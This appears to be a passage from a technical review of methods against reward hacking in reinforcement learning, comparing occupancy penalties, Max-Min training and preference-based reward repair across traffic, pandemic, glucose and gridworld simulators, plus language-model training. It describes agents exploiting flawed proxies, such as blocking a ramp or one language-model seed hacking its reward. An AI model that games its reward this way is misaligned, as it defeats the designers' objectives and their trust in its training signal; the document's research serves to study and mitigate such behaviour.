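*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that ORPO undertrains its discriminator by updating it only a few times per round, and that the resulting policy still visits some states the reference policy rarely or never enters. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return. The paper recorded no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but suggests that the discriminator may have failed to recognise the rare states.

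The paper also proves, under some assumptions, that the average error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, down to a constant that more data doesn't remove. Halving the part that can shrink takes 16 times as much data. The average is over the states that the reference policy visits, so a large error in a state that accounts for one in a million visits hardly affects it, even though a policy could exploit that error.

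### When the guarantee is empty

Dividing by $r$ makes Theorem 5.1 look as if a worse proxy gave a better guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues show that it doesn't, because the guaranteed gain can never exceed

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}.$$

The fraction is 0.49 at a correlation of 0.79 but only 0.10 at a correlation of 0.2. With a weak proxy, the guaranteed improvement is small at best, even for a large change in behaviour.

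The theorem may not guarantee any improvement. If the reference policy already maximises the proxy, the bound cannot exceed zero. There is also no guarantee if every better policy visits states that the reference policy never visits, since the theorem doesn't apply there. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where a better policy stays within the reference policy's states and improves both rewards, yet the bound for every policy is zero or less. They construct other environments where maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. They know of no general condition that separates the two cases, and rely on their experiments to show that the bound is often useful.

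The penalty still protects the designer in these cases. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true return than the reference policy, provided the correlation is right and the optimisation is exact. However, the resulting policy may be no better than the reference policy.

The guarantee requires a policy to stay where the reference policy goes, which can be a severe restriction. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested how often an occupancy penalty could work even in principle. For each of four gridworlds and ten random seeds, the study compared a safe policy, a policy trained on the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. It checked whether any $\lambda$ made the objective with the square root of chi-squared rank the policy trained on the true reward first.

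When the policies mostly took their highest-rated action and occasionally a random one, a penalty strength $\lambda$ that rejected the exploit but kept the good policy existed for six, four, three and none of the ten seeds in the four gridworlds. With a softer rule for choosing actions, it existed for all ten seeds in one gridworld and for none in the other three. In the remaining cases, a penalty strong enough to reject the exploit also rejected the good policy.

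This is a weakness, but the test is stricter than a designer needs. It ranks three finished policies, whereas training with the penalty could find a fourth that improves on the safe policy without being the best possible.

### Language models and heavy-tailed errors

Language models seem to be an exception to all this, since developers have used action penalties on them with some success. The explanation is that in single-turn training, an action penalty already is an occupancy penalty. A prompt $s$ comes from a fixed dataset with probability $\mu_0(s)$, the model writes a response $a$, and the run ends. The occupancy measure is just $\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, so

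$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}=\frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The model's actions cannot affect which prompts it gets, so there are no later states in which small changes could add up. The divergence over states and actions therefore equals the divergence over actions alone, and this holds for every f-divergence. The equality also makes the discriminator unnecessary, because the probability of a response can be calculated directly from both models.

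Developers can instead treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties still agree for KL if the action penalty is a discounted sum over the tokens, without the factor $1-\gamma$. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the ratio of occupancies is a product of the ratios for each token, which KL's logarithm turns into a sum. Chi-squared has no logarithm, so the result doesn't hold for it. The result also doesn't hold for a highway, where a car can reach the same position and speed in many different ways.

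In single-turn training, it makes no difference whether the penalty applies to actions or occupancy, but the choice of divergence still matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true utility and an error, and proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

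Their construction takes the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high value $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q}$, where $q$ is the original total probability of these responses. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. For example, if a reward above $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$, setting $t$ to a million and $c$ to 10 gives a gain of at least about 10 and a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the utility itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original model can be only slightly more useful, so almost all of the gain is error.

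Kwa and colleagues point out that KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness, so replacing the action penalty with a KL penalty on occupancy measures is not enough. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument shows that a gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, is at most the square root of chi-squared, which is about 10,000 in the example. This bound requires the proxy to have finite variance under the reference policy, and proxies with the heaviest tails do not.

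The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that a weaker penalty will more often let both the reward and the divergence grow. If the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the utility without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think it does not hold in practice.

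They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found rewards that look light-tailed. The highest-scoring response from an adversarial search would add only about 0.02 to the average reward if the model gave it 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

The limiting case can't arise in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, because every proxy reward has an upper limit. Cars have a top speed, and infections, restrictions and insulin costs can't fall below zero. The milder version of the problem remains, because a state such as the blocked ramp can be rare under the reference policy and still have an unusually high proxy reward.

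## Which penalty worked best on the three environments?

The guarantee for occupancy penalties assumes that ORPO estimates the divergence accurately and optimises it exactly, so it doesn't establish which penalty works best in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues compared six penalties in each simulator, applying two divergences (KL and chi-squared) to the action distribution and to the occupancy measures over states and over state-action pairs. They tried seven weights for each chi-squared penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, since their theory gives no value for the KL weight. With five random seeds per weight, they needed at least 300 training runs per simulator.

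The table gives the median true reward at each penalty's best weight, with the standard deviation across seeds. Scores nearer zero are better, and the traffic and glucose columns are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 |
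| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 |

All six penalties prevent nearly all of the damage. In glucose, even the worst penalty scores −74.8, compared with −599.0 for no penalty. But a designer could prevent the damage just as well by keeping the reference policy, so it is more useful to compare how much each penalty improves on that policy.

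The next table shows what percentage of the gap each penalty closes between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from the medians above.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, chi-squared | 73% | 0% | −8% |
| Actions, KL | 70% | 1% | −3% |
| States, chi-squared | 7% | 16% | 61% |
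| States, KL | 70% | 21% | 49% |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | 84% | 11% | 86% |
| State-action pairs, KL | 76% | 6% | 81% |

The chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs works best in traffic and glucose, where it closes most of the gap to the true-reward agent. In the pandemic environment, the KL penalty on states works best, but it still leaves 79% of the gap. Perhaps the best pandemic policies behave very differently from the government strategies that the reference policy imitates, in which case a penalty for departing from those strategies would rule out good policies along with bad ones.

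### Occupancy against actions

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action penalties. This holds for state-action occupancy penalties under both divergences in all three environments, but not for state-only penalties in traffic. The chi-squared penalty on state occupancy scores −2.18 in that environment, barely better than the reference policy and far worse than either action penalty.

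So a designer has to choose the right occupancy measure, and the theory may help. The guarantee covers a state-only penalty only if the rewards depend on the state alone. The pandemic rewards nearly meet this condition, since they depend mainly on infections and the current stage of regulation, and state-only penalties do best there. In traffic the rewards include acceleration, and in glucose the proxy is the cost of the insulin the agent gives, so both depend on actions, and state-action penalties do best in both. With only three simulators, this pattern could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't explain why KL on states has a much better median in traffic than chi-squared on states.

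Action penalties brought no clear improvement in the glucose and pandemic simulators. In glucose, none of the 21 weights that Laidlaw and colleagues tried gave a median above the reference policy's score. In the pandemic simulator, one weight did, but only by 0.06, which is no more than the spread between seeds. In traffic, however, both action penalties closed at least 70% of the gap. This fits Laidlaw's earlier detection experiment, where the distance between action distributions identified reward hacking almost perfectly in traffic but much less well in the other two simulators. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp, so a car that does so can be detected from its actions alone.

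### Chi-squared against KL

When the penalty is applied to state-action pairs, chi-squared beats KL in all three environments, though never by much. When it is applied to states, chi-squared is better only in glucose, and when it is applied to actions, only in traffic. Chi-squared is better in five of the nine comparisons, which is weak evidence that it is better in general.

In traffic, KL on states has a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, both in thousands. Four seeds near −1.3 and one near −58 would give almost exactly that spread, so one of the five agents probably learned to block the ramp. A median over five seeds doesn't reflect a single failure. At the next weight up, 2.5 times as large, the median is slightly lower, at −1.47, but the standard deviation is only 0.20. Most designers would prefer the policy trained with the larger weight, but choosing by the median selects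 the smaller weight.

The evidence for chi-squared is stronger on the language-model task, where Laidlaw and colleagues tested only chi-squared and KL penalties because actions and occupancy are equivalent there. The best median scores were 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference model. Five of the nine chi-squared weights beat the reference model, as did two of the nine KL weights. They also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. The models trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of the comparisons. The median for KL was 51.5%, but one seed won only 12%, so it had hacked its reward even at the best KL weight.

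In the tomato gridworld, the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs scores 9.17, the KL penalty on state-action pairs 6.86, and the better of the action penalties 6.33. The reference policy scores 5.86. Training on the true reward gives 8.54, less than training on the flawed proxy with the chi-squared penalty. The true-reward row is therefore the result of one training setup, not a strict upper limit, and a better setup would lower the percentages above.

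### Choosing the weight without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose every best weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did the same when they used these penalties as baselines, and in most environments they also used the true reward to choose the divergence and the type of occupancy measure.

A designer without the true reward could use the weight from the theory, $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Laidlaw's appendix lists the results at every weight, which shows what following the formula would have cost. The table gives the medians for chi-squared on state-action pairs, with traffic and glucose again in thousands. (A few of the appendix's glucose medians differ slightly from those in the main results.)

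| Weight, as a share of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ | Correlation that implies it | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 |
| 2% | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 |
| 5% | 0.999 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 |
| 10% | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 |
| 20% | 0.98 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 |
| 50% | 0.87 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 |

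In the traffic and pandemic environments, setting the penalty weight too far below its best value can make results much worse. At half the best weight, the pandemic score falls from −11.17 to −27.16. In traffic, the median is still good at half the best weight, but the standard deviation is 30, which suggests that two of the five agents blocked the ramp. Glucose is less sensitive to the weight, but a quarter of the best weight still gives a result worse than the reference policy.

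A designer who assumed a correlation of about 0.87 would have set the weight to 50% of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. This weight closes 67% of the gap in traffic and 74% in glucose, compared with 84% and 86% after tuning. In the pandemic environment it closes none of the gap, although chi-squared on states closes 15% at the same weight. So the designer can get most of the benefit in traffic and glucose without using the true reward to tune the weight, at least if they also pick the right occupancy measure.

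The action penalty also works well in traffic. At 50% of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, chi-squared on actions closes 73% of the traffic gap, slightly more than the state-action penalty does at that weight. But in glucose it scores −85.6, clearly below the reference policy.

The glucose result at 100% is harder to reconcile with the theory. That weight is strong enough for the guarantee to hold at any positive correlation, and the agent starts as a copy of the reference policy. Yet the median falls from −72.6 to −113.3, so training under the strongest penalty made a safe policy worse. Errors in the discriminator are a likely cause, because a large weight magnifies them along with the penalty. Raising the weight until the agent seems safe is therefore not reliable either.

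The order of the steps in ORPO also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tried updating the policy before the discriminator in each round, so the penalty was based on the previous round's policy. Scores fell only a little in traffic and glucose. In the pandemic environment, the best chi-squared score fell from −10.68 to −11.51, losing more than half of its improvement over the reference policy, and the spread between seeds more than doubled.

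### Training against the worst possible true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* re-runs ORPO on the suite and compares it with Max-Min. Max-Min finds the reward that gives the current policy its lowest return among all possible true rewards with correlation $r$ to the proxy, and trains the policy directly on it. This reward is the worst case behind the paper's bound.

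This worst reward has an explicit formula. With $\tilde Z$ for the rescaled proxy, $g$ for the policy's gain in it and $\rho$ for the occupancy ratio, as before, it is

$$R^*(s,a)=r\,\tilde Z(s,a)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\rho(s,a)-1-g\,\tilde Z(s,a)}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}}.$$

The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy accounts for. The second term lowers the reward where the policy goes more often than the reference policy does, after removing the part of that difference that the proxy explains. The rest of the algorithm is much like ORPO.

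A variant, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. This excludes many rewards that no designer would have in mind.

These are the true rewards in the original units, with glucose in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
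| ORPO, discriminator trained for longer | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | −9.90 | not run |

The traffic scores can't be compared with Laidlaw's, because the reference policy scores −1,004 here and −2,280 there. No method in the table is best in all three environments. The original ORPO is best in traffic but scores below the reference policy in the pandemic environment, where Laidlaw's tuned ORPO scored above it. Training the discriminator for longer removes the pandemic shortfall but worsens the traffic score.

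The pandemic scores also show each policy's political cost, because the true reward is the proxy plus a political term. Max-Min scores the same on both rewards, so it has no political cost. Linear Max-Min scores −5.93 on the proxy and −9.90 on the true reward, a political cost of about 4, which is the highest in the table. It exploits the term missing from the proxy more than any other method, but still has the best true reward because it gains even more from fewer infections or lighter restrictions.

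Max-Min has by far the best worst-case reward. In traffic, its worst case is 268 standard deviations below the reference policy, compared with 19,600 below for ORPO. Max-Min trains on this quantity, so the result is not surprising. The reference policy scores exactly 0 on this measure, so the worst-case bound doesn't show that any Max-Min policy improves on it, though all of them did. When the true reward can use only the proxy's features, Linear Max-Min has a positive worst case, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, but both turn negative once the true reward's own features are allowed.

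The paper suggests using the feature weights in the worst-case reward to diagnose a flawed proxy. In traffic, the worst case for Max-Min puts nearly all its weight on the gap between cars, which the proxy and true rewards treat identically, and almost none on speed, where the flaw is. In the pandemic environment, the worst cases for ORPO and Linear Max-Min put a large weight on political cost, but only when the list of features includes it. A designer who forgot political cost when writing the proxy would probably leave it off that list too.

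### Can the worst case replace the true reward in tuning?

Max-Min also needs a value for $r$, and the choice matters much more than it does for ORPO. As $r$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9, ORPO's weight falls from 99% to 44% of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The corresponding factor in Max-Min, $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, falls from 9.9 to 0.48, about a twentyfold change. When both methods were trained at nine values of $r$ in each simulator, Max-Min beat the reference policy in 8 of the 27 cases, and ORPO beat it in 15.

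However, the paper chose the $r$ for Max-Min that gave the best worst-case return, which can be computed without the true reward. In all three simulators, this rule picked one of the few values that beat the reference policy. In the pandemic, it picked the value with the highest true reward. In glucose, it picked 0.9, which scored −48.2, although 0.8 scored −33.3. The rule is the paper's most practical result because it replaces the step in Laidlaw's procedure that a designer couldn't carry out. But it doesn't transfer to ORPO. On the paper's ORPO runs, it would have picked a policy that matched the reference in the pandemic and one that did worse than the reference in glucose.

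The paper recommends that designers who know nothing about $r$ start with a moderate value, based on results at 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic and the tomato gridworld. Its pandemic and glucose results contradict this advice, because at those values Max-Min scores about −19 in the pandemic and below −113 in glucose, much worse than the reference policy in both.

A designer could instead estimate $r$ by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If 100 independent steps gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63. ORPO's weight would then be between 77% and 94% of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, so a rough estimate is enough to apply the formula. Max-Min's factor would be between 1.2 and 2.8, and the designer would still need the worst-case rule, or many more scored steps, to choose within that range.

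## Can the proxy reward be repaired instead?

A penalty limits how far the agent can exploit a flawed proxy but leaves the proxy unchanged. If people are available to judge behaviour, a designer can use their judgements to correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) to do this and tested it on the three simulators and the tomato gridworld.

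### How PBRR works

PBRR keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction $g$, a neural network that outputs a number for each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows):

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\tilde R(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

The correction starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the corrected reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
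3. Form every pair with one trajectory from each policy, and ask a judge which of the two is better.
4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

In the first round on the merge layout, the agent trains with average speed as its reward and learns to park on the ramp. The judge compares the agent's runs with runs in which the reference policy merges, and prefers the runs with merging. Nobody has to predict the exploit, because the agent finds it during training and the reference policy provides runs without it for comparison.

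Fitting the correction requires a model of how judgements depend on reward. PBRR uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that the judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_1)-\hat R(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\hat R(\tau)$ is the discounted total reward along a trajectory. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

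The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\mathcal L^{+}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L^{-}.$$

- $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ adds up $-\log P$ of the judge's actual choices, so it is low when the corrected reward reproduces them.
- $\mathcal L^{+}$ covers the pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. It is the average of $g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2$, so it keeps the correction near zero on both trajectories.
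- $\mathcal L^{-}$ covers the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. It is the average of $g^2$ on the preferred trajectory only.

An invented example shows why the last part matters. Suppose the proxy totals are 5 for a parked run, 3 for the reference policy's merge, and 4 for a smoother merge that no policy has tried yet. The judge prefers the reference merge to the parked run, but the uncorrected proxy gives that preference a probability of only 12%. To raise this to 95%, the correction has to shift the gap between the two runs by 5.

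$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ alone has the same value whether the correction lowers the parked run's reward or raises the reference merge's. If the correction does half of each, the parked run's reward falls to 2.5 and the reference merge's rises to 5.5. The next agent will then copy the reference policy, because the smoother merge gets only 4. $\mathcal L^{-}$ penalizes raising the preferred run's reward, so the parked run's reward falls to about 0 instead and the smoother merge becomes the best option.

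$\mathcal L^{+}$ prevents $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ from inflating a reward that is already right. Even when the proxy correctly ranks one merge above a slower one, $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ still falls a little whenever the gap between their rewards grows, so on its own it would keep widening that gap.

The two extra terms also help locate the fault. Both the parked run and the merge include ordinary highway driving. Since the correction must stay near zero on the merge, the reduction falls mainly on transitions that only the parked run contains, such as standing still on the ramp. This isn't guaranteed, because the terms square each run's total correction, so positive and negative corrections within a run can cancel out.

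Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the loss for optimistic proxies, meaning proxies that are never lower than the true reward. The pandemic proxy is a good example. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print the political cost that it omits. The government pays this cost when it raises the stage of regulation by one while the share $\rho$ of people infected, critically ill or dead is below 0.5%:

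$$10\left(\frac{0.005-\rho}{0.005}\right)^2.$$

With no infections, the penalty is 10, the same as the reward's penalty for 100 days at the strictest stage. A correction therefore only has to cover the days when the government tightens restrictions too early. The glucose proxy penalizes insulin that the patient needs, so it is not optimistic.

PBRR can also stop improving too soon. Once the new policy beats the reference policy and the proxy ranks those pairs correctly, $\mathcal L^{+}$ discourages further changes, even if the proxy underrates a still better policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this. They set both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, so that the weights shrink as such pairs accumulate and the data can eventually override the assumption of optimism.

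### What the theory covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first bounds cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. If the states and actions are finite and the true return is a weighted sum of known features, regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

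This bound applies to a variant of PBRR that was not tested on the simulators. When comparing the current policy with the reference policy would provide too little information, this variant instead compares the two policies whose comparison would be most informative. Finding those two policies is intractable with neural-network rewards, so the tested version always compares the current policy with the reference policy.

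In tests on three random problems with six states each, the variant's regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$. This required setting the algorithm's confidence far higher than the theorem allows, because at the theorem's setting the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

The second result, which applies to the tested version, is that if training produces the same policy two rounds in a row, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The policy is therefore not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

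The proof assumes that the judge compares trajectories by their regret, which is what each decision cost relative to the best decision available at that moment, added up over the run. A driver who merges well and then meets a traffic jam has no regret. The argument has three steps:

1. The current policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so its trajectories have zero regret under that reward. The reference policy's trajectories can't have less.
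2. The policy hasn't changed since the last round, so the judge has already compared its trajectories with the reference policy's, and the corrected reward reproduces every one of those judgements.
3. The current policy's trajectories therefore have no more regret than the reference policy's under the true reward either, and its true return is at least as high.

Each step depends on a strong assumption. The judge must never make a mistake, the comparisons must include every trajectory that either policy can produce, and training must find the optimal policy. In the experiments, the judgements were noisy, and they were based on total reward because regret takes too much compute to calculate in these simulators. The theorem therefore covers the tested algorithm but not the labels it learned from. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

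### Simulated judges

Each preference was sampled from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward, instead of coming from a human judge. This is common practice in research on learning from preferences.

Such a judge's error rate depends on the units of the reward. A lead of 10 in total reward produces a wrong label about once in 22,000 comparisons. In Laidlaw's traffic task, the ramp-blocking agent scored about 55,000 below the reference policy, so with a gap anywhere near that size, the simulated judge would almost never prefer a blocked ramp. In the pandemic task, Laidlaw's best penalised policy was only 2 points above the reference, a gap that produces a wrong label about 12% of the time.

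The simulated judge compares complete runs, except in glucose, where it compares thirds of a 20-day run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose long runs because earlier research had found that people don't judge short clips by their total reward. But a person would find it hard to compare two 192-day epidemics, and the number of comparisons is large:

| Environment | Runs from each policy, per round | Comparisons per round |
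|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 |
| Glucose | 39 | 1,521 |
| Tomato gridworld | 19 | 361 |

At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours to judge the 6,241 comparisons in a single pandemic round. The work could take less time, because the comparisons all involve the same 158 runs, and ranking those runs would answer every comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this many labels from experts would be prohibitively expensive.

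### The competing methods

PBRR had five competitors. One trains on the unchanged proxy with a divergence penalty, tuned with the true reward, and uses no preferences.

Two other methods learn a reward from scratch, without using the proxy. One trains five reward networks and collects judgements on the pairs where the networks disagree most. The other compares the current policy with the reference policy, as PBRR does, and adds a divergence penalty during policy training.

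The remaining two are based on residual reward modelling. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) also keep an existing reward and learn a correction from preferences. They developed the method for robots, where the existing reward might be the negative distance between a robot's hand and an object. They rescale the existing reward to a standard size and limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. They use the ordinary preference loss and add nothing like $\mathcal L^{+}$ or $\mathcal L^{-}$.

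The residual method works well on the tasks it was tested on, which do not include the three simulators. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to press a button. Starting from a reward learned from demonstrations, ordinary fine-tuning levelled off at a 20% success rate, while the residual method reached 100%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used residual reward modelling both alone and with a divergence penalty. When used alone, the method compares the current policy's runs with each other. They examined why this fails in the gridworld, where the agent heads for the sprinkler to exploit the proxy. Some of its runs pass more tomatoes on the way, and the judge prefers those, so the correction raises the reward for these few tomatoes. The next agent visits the same part of the grid, so the comparisons never cover the rest. On the merge layout, comparing two runs in which a car stays parked would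 presumably be just as uninformative.

Cao's robots probably avoided this trap because their starting rewards already led them towards the goal. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage on the suite. Its description includes the correction's limit of 1 per step but not the rescaling of the proxy. Without rescaling, a correction that small might not outweigh a proxy measured in metres per second.

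### Results by environment

The main results are averaged over three random seeds and scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and PPO trained on the true reward scores 1. PBRR ended up above the reference policy in all four environments and matched or beat every competitor.

| Environment | After two corrections | Significantly ahead of every other preference-based method in some round? | Longer training on the repaired reward |
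|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | level with learning from scratch | no | same or better |
| Pandemic | ahead of all | yes | better |
| Glucose | ahead of all | yes | eventually worse |
| Tomato gridworld | ahead of all | yes | not reported |

For the significance tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used nine seeds, dropped the two best and two worst scores, averaged the middle five, and computed 95% confidence intervals. One significant round out of several would be weak evidence by itself, but PBRR's average was at least as high as every other tested method's in every round of comparisons from the second onwards, including in traffic.

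However, dropping the two worst seeds is a problem when evaluating a safety method, because if two of the nine traffic agents had blocked the ramp, the average would not show it.

The significance tests also cover only PBRR and the four other methods that learn from preferences, not the pure divergence penalty. The evidence for PBRR's advantage over the penalty therefore comes only from the original three seeds.

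A score of 1 is not the best possible result. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) presents PromptPO, which has a language model write the policy. On the same simulators, with reward functions from Pan and colleagues, PromptPO's policies did substantially better than PPO's best in traffic and glucose within the same limit on simulator steps. So a PBRR score near 1 means that the repaired reward is about as useful to PPO as the true reward, but a better training method might still reveal a difference between the two rewards.

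Longer training is a harder test of a repaired reward because it gives the agent more time to find remaining errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards, with new seeds and more steps than during the repair. The glucose policies were near-optimal at first but eventually got worse, probably because they reached situations that no comparison had covered and where the repaired reward was still wrong.

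The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair, which makes the length of training a safety setting. In the three simulators the agent starts as a copy of the reference policy, so stopping early also limits how far it can move from that policy, much as a penalty does. The glucose repair used far fewer steps per policy than Laidlaw's penalised agents did.

### Which parts of PBRR matter

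With only the ordinary preference loss, PBRR scored lower and was less stable in all four environments. In the gridworld, this happened for the same reason as in the invented merging example. The correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, so the agent went to those and ignored the others.

Removing one of the two extra terms worsened the results only in the pandemic and glucose simulators. Removing $\mathcal L^{+}$ did more harm in the pandemic simulator, and removing $\mathcal L^{-}$ did more harm in the glucose simulator. In the traffic simulator, either term alone was enough.

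The choice of comparisons also matters. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used PBRR's loss in residual reward modelling, it still needed more preferences than PBRR in every environment except traffic. They also tested a version of PBRR in which half the comparisons used pairs from the current policy alone. This slowed progress in the gridworld and pandemic environments and lowered later scores in glucose, though it led to a better final result in the pandemic environment.

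Surprisingly, PBRR's scores hardly changed when a randomly initialised network replaced the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy doesn't have to be good and only has to visit different situations from the exploiting policy. If so, designers would not need a trusted policy for many tasks. However, agents in the main experiments started from the reference policy's weights, and the paper doesn't specify whether the agents in this test started from the random network's. The theorem also loses its value here, because it would only guarantee a policy no worse than a random one.

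Noisier judgements were tested only in the gridworld, where every difference in total reward was divided by a temperature before the label was drawn. A temperature of 1.1 had no effect, but a temperature of 2 lowered the scores. At a temperature of 2, a judge who would have been right 90% of the time is right only 75% of the time. Random noise doesn't represent the systematic mistakes that real judges may also make, such as always preferring lighter restrictions.

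PBRR needs a proxy that contains some information. It failed to reach near-optimal scores in the gridworld when the proxy was a random network.

The repair method worked better on proxies meant to be pessimistic. In traffic, for example, one round of comparisons repaired a proxy that left out the reward for speed. The pandemic test is less informative than it seems, because its proxy is actually optimistic by the paper's own definition. It makes the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller, which raises the proxy above the true reward.

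### Is repair better than a penalty?

PBRR's better scores don't show that it makes better use of the same information, because it learned from hundreds or thousands of judgements per round while the pure penalty used none.

A designer could use preference data to choose the strength of a penalty, but this would probably not have closed the gap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues already used the true reward to choose the penalty's settings, and using preferences could hardly have led to a better choice from the same list. In traffic, however, the chosen weight was the largest they tried for that divergence, so a stronger penalty might have scored higher.

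The ablations provide a fairer comparison. One used PBRR's loss to train the version of residual reward modelling with a divergence penalty. Since that version also compares the current policy with the reference, the result was in effect PBRR plus a penalty. It needed more preferences than plain PBRR in every environment except traffic. With a mediocre reference policy, adding a penalty to the repair mostly held the agent back.

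The pandemic environment offers the best evidence for repair, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same reference policy there as Laidlaw and colleagues. In Laidlaw's experiments, the best penalty closed only 21% of the gap to training on the true reward. PBRR nearly closed it, though with a different training setup. The preferences contain information about the missing political cost, whereas a penalty can only keep the agent close to the policies of governments that happened to take that cost into account.

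The weaker reference policies in traffic and glucose put the penalty at a disadvantage. Laidlaw's penalties used better reference policies and no preference data, and they closed more than 80% of the gap in both simulators. A designer who already has a good reference policy may therefore gain little from collecting thousands of preference judgements.

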